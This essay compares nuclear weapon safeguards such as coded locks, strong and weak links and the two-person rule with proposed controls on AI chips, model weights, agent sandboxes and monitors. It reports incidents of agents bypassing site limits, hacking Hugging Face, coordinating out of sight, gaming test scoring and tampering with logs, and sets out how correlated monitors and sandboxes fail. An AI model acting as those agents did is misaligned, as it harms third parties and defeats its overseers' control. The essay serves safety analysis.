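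That seems convincing against an attacker who edits circuits one at a time. It does much less against someone who finds a design flaw, or a state that tampers with the chips during manufacture. Petrie lists both attacks and suggests audits and mixed designs. These precautions are reasonable, but so far they exist only on paper. Sandia's engineers also had reasonable expectations of how circuit boards would fail, which proved wrong when they burned some. Ma and Forzani's work doesn't help here because it assumes the attacker can't alter the chip.

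One government owns American nuclear weapons and decides who gets the codes. But an AI chip's owner, its manufacturer, the manufacturer's government and a foreign rival could all claim a say in its use. In his paper, Petrie sets aside the question of who should authorize use.

Sharing the key among several parties, such as governments, limits abuse by any one of them. Suppose five parties hold keys. If all five must sign, a thief needs every key, but any single party can stop everyone's chips by refusing. If any three are enough, three corrupt parties can approve whatever they like, and it also takes three to block a job. In general, if *k* of *n* parties must sign, any *k* of them can misuse the system and any *n* − *k* + 1 can paralyze it. These two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed *n*, making misuse harder makes paralysis easier, which is the same "always/never" conflict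 found in nuclear weapons.

Aarne and Petrie worry that one bloc could build flaws into the licence mechanism to restrict another bloc's chips. One of their remedies is to pass everything through two processors, one made by each bloc, and to lock the device if the outputs differ. This should stop either side from secretly approving a forbidden job, but it also seems to let either side lock the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and colleagues also consider a baseline of permitted uses that no one could later revoke, which addresses the problem more directly.

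Even honest key-holders need to know what they are approving, but the details of a training run are often trade secrets that a regulator may not be able to see. Sastry and colleagues hope cryptographic proofs could establish certain facts about a run without revealing the rest, though they say this needs more research.

Owners' desire for convenience could also weaken the locks. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection doesn't shut down a data center. Owners will want licences that last longer, or a signing key on site. A key on site would do little to restrain the owner, just as the Minuteman locks did little to restrain crews who already had the enabling code in the launch center.

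A locked warhead is harmless because it can't detonate. Locking an AI chip stops it from computing, but a model trained on it earlier may already be running elsewhere. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model on any suitable hardware.

Petrie and colleagues propose encrypting a model's weights before they leave the chip, so that only approved chips can decrypt them. If this worked, it would tie the model to the lock in a way that ordinary licences don't. The weights would have to be encrypted from the beginning, since one unencrypted copy would defeat the scheme. It also does nothing about models whose developers have published the weights, and Gomes notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

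Locking AI chips can itself do damage, because they may be running services that people rely on. A nuclear weapon sits unused almost all the time, so locking it interrupts nothing. Sastry and colleagues warn that criminals or a misaligned AI system could use a remote off-switch to attack such services. Petrie notes that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would be permanently disabled.

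Throttling a chip is less severe than locking it, but the chip remains usable. At an 80 percent reduction, five throttled chips can do the work of one normal chip if the work can be divided evenly among them. Someone must also decide when to throttle, and Ma and Forzani treat detecting dangerous behavior as a separate, unsolved problem.

PALs are a reasonable precedent for building a lock into a device and making it hard to bypass. They offer much less support for the idea that locking a chip controls the danger, because a dangerous model can be copied off the chip as a file.

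### Two-person control of model weights

The two-person rule fits AI better when applied to a model's weights. A developer can keep unreleased weights in a few known places. As with nuclear weapons, the potential threats include employees with legitimate access. The rule would have to prevent unauthorized copying of the weights, an act specific enough for a second person to recognize.

Limiting who has access to a model's weights reduces the number of possible thieves, but each person who still has access might be able to act alone, which a two-person rule is meant to prevent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that building a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to its weights. Its first line of defense is "least privilege", which means giving access only to people who need it and only for as long as they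 need it. A dedicated team also watches for unusual activity.

Under two-person control, the storage system would release the weights, or the key that decrypts them, only after a second authorized employee approved the request. A system that needs two separate keys resembles a vault with two locks. A company policy that asks employees to get a colleague's approval is weaker, because an employee can ignore it.

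A two-person rule would work differently in a data center than in a missile silo. A data center loads a model's weights onto many machines automatically, and two employees could not approve each load. Software has to approve the loads instead, so anyone who can change that software without a second person's approval can get around the rule. Changes to the software therefore need two people's approval as well. The second person also has to understand a request well enough to spot a wrong step, as on a nuclear team, and that is hard when all they see is a line in an approval queue.

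A physical limit can back up two-person control. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends hardware that caps the speed of data leaving a data center. If the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than eleven days. The cap can still leave enough bandwidth for answers to users, which are mostly short text. Two employees who conspire would defeat two-person control, but they would still have to wait for the transfer, find a way to change the cap, or carry the weights out on a disk.

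All of this is hard to do against a capable state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. It still recommends confining weights to a few data centers, because anyone monitoring how a model is used has to monitor every running copy.

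Two-person control of the file containing a model's weights leaves a bigger gap once a company deploys the model, because it doesn't restrict the requests users send over the internet while the weights stay in place. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten training examples, for under $0.20. They used OpenAI's own service for customizing its models and didn't need a copy of the weights.

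Guarding a nuclear weapon largely controls how it is used, but a deployed model is in use all the time, mostly in ways the company wants. Requiring two people to agree before releasing a model or removing a safeguard would be useful, but they couldn't approve every answer, and their agreement wouldn't stop a model that works around its own limits.

### Sharing locks with rivals

PALs are also a precedent for helping a rival make its own dangerous technology safer. The United States had an interest in Soviet weapons being hard to use without authority, for the same reason it wanted locks on its own weapons.

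In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when such help succeeds. His cases are American dealings with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, Russia and China in the 1990s, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. American officials shared the basic idea of PALs with the Soviets despite Cold War hostility. Later they cooperated extensively with Russia on nuclear safety and security, but withheld more advanced technology from China and Pakistan.

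Ding finds that complex devices are harder to transfer because helping another country adopt them requires closer contact. Officials can explain the principle of a coded lock in a conversation, but fitting a modern lock deep inside a warhead means discussing how the warhead works, which neither side wants to reveal. American and Russian weapons scientists had years of direct exchanges to build trust. Exchanges with Chinese laboratories also began in the 1990s but ended in 1999.

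By this standard, chip locks would be difficult to share. Publishing the design, as Petrie and colleagues propose, would help with the software and the processor's logic, which outsiders can check. The enclosure is harder because, according to Aarne and Petrie, physical defenses are a less established science than cryptography and may need a close joint effort to design. The recipient would also worry about hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the U.S. National Security Agency planted subtle flaws in two encryption standards.

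When the United States told the Soviet Union about PALs, Soviet leaders kept their own codes, and nobody in Washington could lock or unlock a Soviet weapon. This precedent therefore supports giving a rival a lock that it controls itself, but a quorum of states with power over one another's chips would require far more trust.

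## Whether accident-safety principles work when the hazard is an AI system

Few writers on AI explicitly draw on strong links and weak links. One AI safety researcher read about them in *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, and concluded in informal notes that these devices had probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions. The researcher also saw something like the "always/never" conflict in the software that developers put around AI models to control them, because tighter checks make a model safer but less useful. The researcher doesn't say in the notes what a strong link for an AI system would be.

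The nuclear principles are also known in software safety. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson calls the combination of isolation, incompatibility and inoperability "brilliant" and gives part of the credit to simple mechanical parts. She cites her 1995 book, *Safeware*. But she doesn't recommend building AI systems this way, because she considers AI "unassurable" and wants it kept out of the systems that command nuclear weapons.

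Other writers draw on different nuclear safeguards. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, wanted to find "the permissive action link for AI". *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) starts from the several layers of protection in nuclear reactors, but warns that spare hardware helps less when the failure is in software. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) cites the guarding of warheads as evidence that societies rely on physical barriers, not good character, when the stakes are high. This is overstated, because the United States also screens and trains everyone on a two-person team, and for decades the Navy trusted its submarine crews without coded locks.

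### Isolation

Isolation works in a warhead because designers can enclose the dangerous parts and leave very few openings. According to *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a developer making the same argument about an AI system would have to show that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels and cannot cause unacceptable harm through them. The paper rates this argument as strong in practice but weak on scalability, meaning how well it would hold for much more powerful systems.

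A model that can communicate only with a few trusted developers may meet both conditions. An agent with web access fails the first, since every site with a form is another channel. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its model Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions during tests and internal use. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to governments. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This restores some isolation, but it resembles sealing the exclusion region completely, because it blocks the web use that customers want from agents.

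Separate enclosures don't guarantee isolation either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face over several days and coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, about 1,200 agents used the board from separate sandboxes, enclosed environments meant to contain them. Axios concluded in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments.

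*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of unreleased models and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic did find models exploiting mistakes in the sandboxes' configuration, though without compromising any outside system. A sandbox depends on people setting it up correctly, so it is partly a procedural constraint.

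The best reply is to give the agent only one way to act and to guard it. Agents act mainly through tool calls. The model writes a request to run a named function, and other software runs it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) observes that the model itself or improvised checks in the application currently decide whether the function runs, and it proposes a standard authorization step before each call. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) puts the final decision in a separate program that the agent can't alter from within its own memory. Before reaching that program, a request must pass four checkpoints, any of which can refuse it.

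This is much more practical than trying to make every website safe, but the gate has to be the only way out. One of the kernel's four checkpoints exists to catch requests that bypass the application through misconfigured servers or exposed debugging ports.

The gate also has to detect what it should block. A warhead's barrier blocks energy, which engineers can measure. Donnell acknowledges that every barrier leaks a little, so designers work out how much leakage they can allow. Nobody can set a similar allowance for an agent's messages, because even a one-line message can contain a stolen password.

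### Incompatibility

A unique signal protects against a source that isn't trying to produce it. Mueller and colleagues note in a footnote that the seals and other safeguards at the point where an operator inserts the signal are meant to stop only a "friendly fiddler", such as a curious crew member, and not a determined adversary. The odds that Sandia calculated for damaged wiring also assume that the source isn't trying to produce the signal, so they don't apply to an agent that can look up the pattern, which is usually unclassified.

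This matters even if an agent isn't hostile, as long as it keeps looking for ways to complete its task. In Greenblatt's summary, agents took less than four hours to find a general way to cheat on their test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, including by tampering with logs.

A developer can respond by making the signal secret, as in PALs rather than strong links. Approval could be a cryptographic signature made with a key that the agent can't reach, so even a system that tried to guess the signature would have no realistic chance. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) includes a similar rule that no component that learns from data may authorize a consequential action or change the limits on its own autonomy. It also has a version of lock-up, in which the agent can't retry after a set number of recoverable failures and must stop, wait or pass the problem to a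 reviewer.

Leveson would probably welcome merging safety and security. She argues that engineers should use the same methods to prevent a loss whether an operator gives a bad command by mistake or an intruder tricks the operator into giving it.

However, a signature shows only that the key holder approved something. An agent might describe its action misleadingly, or the action might not turn out as the person expected. Leveson tells of a Navy pilot who aimed at the aircraft ahead and gave the command to fire a dummy missile, as planned. An antenna was in the way, so the software, working as designed, responded to his genuine command by firing a live missile from a better position.

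Sandia also required every safety subsystem to trace back to a human action. If an agent makes thousands of requests a day, people will be tempted to approve them in bulk or let another program approve them. The approval would then be stored inside the system, which is what Mueller and colleagues tried to prevent.

They also ruled out relying on a circuit or program to detect and block accidental entries at the point where the operator enters the signal, because an accident might disable the detector. Many AI safeguards rely on this kind of detection. For example, Anthropic has built a classifier, an automated detector, that looks for models probing or escaping a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is useful because it may catch behavior that nobody thought to write a rule against, but any action it misses goes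 ahead. A strong link stays shut until the right signal arrives, so a gate that refuses every consequential action without a valid approval is closer to the nuclear design.

Sandia's decision to make only a few parts critical to safety, and to test those parts thoroughly, carries over best. Developers can't fully predict a large model's behavior, but they can test a small authorization program that doesn't learn. In the *Unfireable Safety Kernel* design, the routes through which the program enforces its decisions are fixed when engineers build it. Such a program can apply only simple rules. It could reject a payment over $100, for example, but it couldn't tell whether code contained a subtle flaw.

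### Inoperability

Donnell explains that Sandia could promise safety in accidents nobody had foreseen because, at some level of damage, the weapon can no longer work. The fire that threatens the barrier also destroys the capacitor. AI systems lack this property, since defeating a model's safeguards usually leaves the model fully working.

Copying makes an AI model harder to disable, because destroying one copy works only if there are no others. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) treats the erasure of all copies as the AI equivalent of death. Klyman and Piliero note that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

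The closest thing to a weak link in current designs is the agent's dependence on the *Unfireable Safety Kernel*. The agent won't start if it can't reach the kernel, and it stops taking consequential actions if the connection is lost for longer than a set period. Losing the safeguard therefore disables the agent, as it should. But the agent may be able to act until that period runs out, and it can resume once the connection is restored, whereas a melted capacitor disables a weapon immediately and permanently. This dependence also doesn't prevent someone from running a copy of the agent without the kernel.

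A decryption key might come closer. If every stored copy of the weights were encrypted, destroying the only key would make them all useless. Running copies would still have to be shut down, and any unencrypted copy would still work. The developer would also have a strong reason to keep a spare key, because losing the only one would destroy a very expensive model. The military can accept losing one warhead in a fire, but a company may have only one leading model.

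Tao instead proposes controlling the electricity that people supply to AI chips, using physical switches that no software can operate. This would stop a model confined to a known data center but not a copy elsewhere, and Tao concedes that enforcing such controls across a vast number of users would be extremely difficult.

Physical limits are more convincing where the AI operates a machine. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded AI Agent Systems at the Edge* (2026) describes a fixed layer of ordinary software that checks every command before the machine carries it out. It would block any command to overheat a boiler or move a robot arm outside safe limits, whichever model issued it. Its developers have so far assessed the design only on paper. A mechanical pressure-relief valve on the boiler would be stronger still, since it would work even if someone changed the software.

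These limits work because the danger is a temperature or movement outside a known safe range. They offer no protection against an agent that does harm by writing code or persuading people.

### Two monitors built on similar models

Where a fixed rule can't recognize harm, developers often use one AI model to monitor another. Adding a second monitor could make this much safer if the two monitors fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which five safety techniques each fail one time in 100. If their failures were independent, all five would fail together only once in 10 billion times.

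Two monitors built on similar models probably wouldn't fail independently. They learned from much of the same text, often through similar training, so a misleading explanation that fools one would probably fool the other. If the agent they monitor comes from the same family of models, it may have the same blind spots. Sandia tried to avoid common-mode failure by giving its two strong links different designs.

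Changing how the monitors' verdicts are combined solves only part of the problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* gives each check a veto, so that a good result on one can't cancel out a bad result on another. But if the checks all make the same mistake, none of them triggers a veto. The *Unfireable Safety Kernel* paper acknowledges that its gates could all give false reports together, and it adds a log, which lets people discover this afterwards if nobody has altered it.

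Developers could get more independence by combining an AI monitor with a fixed rule and a human reviewer, since these are likely to make different mistakes. Unlike Sandia, they can also run two monitors on thousands of test cases without destroying anything. Suppose each monitor misses 5 percent of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, only 0.25 percent of harmful actions would get past both. If tests showed that 4 percent did, the second monitor would be adding very little. Even a good result would apply only to the kinds of harm in the tests.

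### Test results and the one-in-a-million limit

Tests of an AI system can also produce a failure rate, but it isn't directly comparable with the nuclear limit. Suppose testers deliberately weaken a sandbox, and a model uses credentials or files from outside it in 3 percent of scenarios.

The 3 percent in the example and the one-in-a-million limit for nuclear weapons measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is 30,000 times less safe. The nuclear figure is the chance that, given an accident, every barrier fails and a nuclear detonation follows. The 3 percent is how often a model takes an opening when testers have weakened the barrier on purpose, and most such cases would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion. A closer nuclear equivalent would be how often stray current reaches the strong link in a crash, which Sandia never needed to be rare.

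Combining the two figures can still show how good the other barriers would need to be. Suppose a developer wanted no more than one serious harm per million openings. If the model took 3 percent of them, the remaining barriers could fail in only about one in 30,000 of those cases. American weapons had 32 accidents in three decades, but widely used agents might meet a million openings in a short time, which would mean about one serious harm even at the developer's target rate.

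Testers could measure a rate like this directly, whereas the nuclear figure rests on physics and judgment. But a measurement on one model may be a poor guide to the next, and a model that detects signs of a test may behave differently in real use. Sandia's testers did not face this second problem with circuit boards.

### Peurifoy's campaign

Even a good safety device gives no protection until it is installed. Sandia had the essential devices by about 1972, the year of its report *Approaches for Achieving Nuclear Weapon Electrical System Safety in Abnormal Environments*, but some older weapons without them stayed on alert until 1990.

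Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, and the accident reports alarmed him. He required the new safety devices in every new design. He and his vice president, Glenn Fowler, also wanted to refit or retire the older weapons. Some Sandia managers objected that a refit would suggest the laboratory had made mistakes, that it would take money from research, and that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones. Fowler put the warning in writing in 1974, and the government ordered studies in response. By 1990 Peurifoy and his allies had given briefings to about 5,000 people.

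The armed forces had some grounds for caution, because in the 1960s a safety device from Livermore had caused so much trouble in a submarine warhead that the Navy had to replace every one. Money was a weaker excuse, since refitting the two most widely used Air Force bombs would have cost about $360 million, at a time when the Air Force planned to spend at least $10 billion equipping B-52s with cruise missiles.

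Adding the devices to new weapons was much easier. The Air Force supported them if they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and none of its own money. Peurifoy also refused to approve any new bomb or warhead that lacked them, and without his signature it couldn't enter the stockpile. He had no such power over weapons the armed forces already held. The Pentagon agreed in 1979 to refit some of those, provided the cost didn't interfere with buying new ones. Work on one common bomb, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out.

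In September 1980, a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from them, but this near miss didn't settle the matter either. The decisive push came from outside the weapons program, after Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989. Glenn took the problem to the secretary of energy, James Watkins, who raised it with the secretary of defense, Dick Cheney. After newspaper articles and congressional hearings, Cheney took the last major weapon of concern, a short-range missile carried by bombers, off alert in June 1990 and made the decision permanent that December.

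Peurifoy's experience suggests that people are most likely to adopt a safeguard voluntarily when it comes with a new product, causes users little inconvenience and is supported by someone who can block the release. AI developers replace their models far more often than governments replace warheads, so they have more chances to add safeguards. They can also act faster than the Pentagon did, as Anthropic showed when it cut off web access, though it did so after an incident. A company that restricts its agents also takes on a burden that its competitors may avoid. *Before the Tool Call* cites an industry study in which 90 percent of government organizations had no controls to keep AI agents to their approved purposes.
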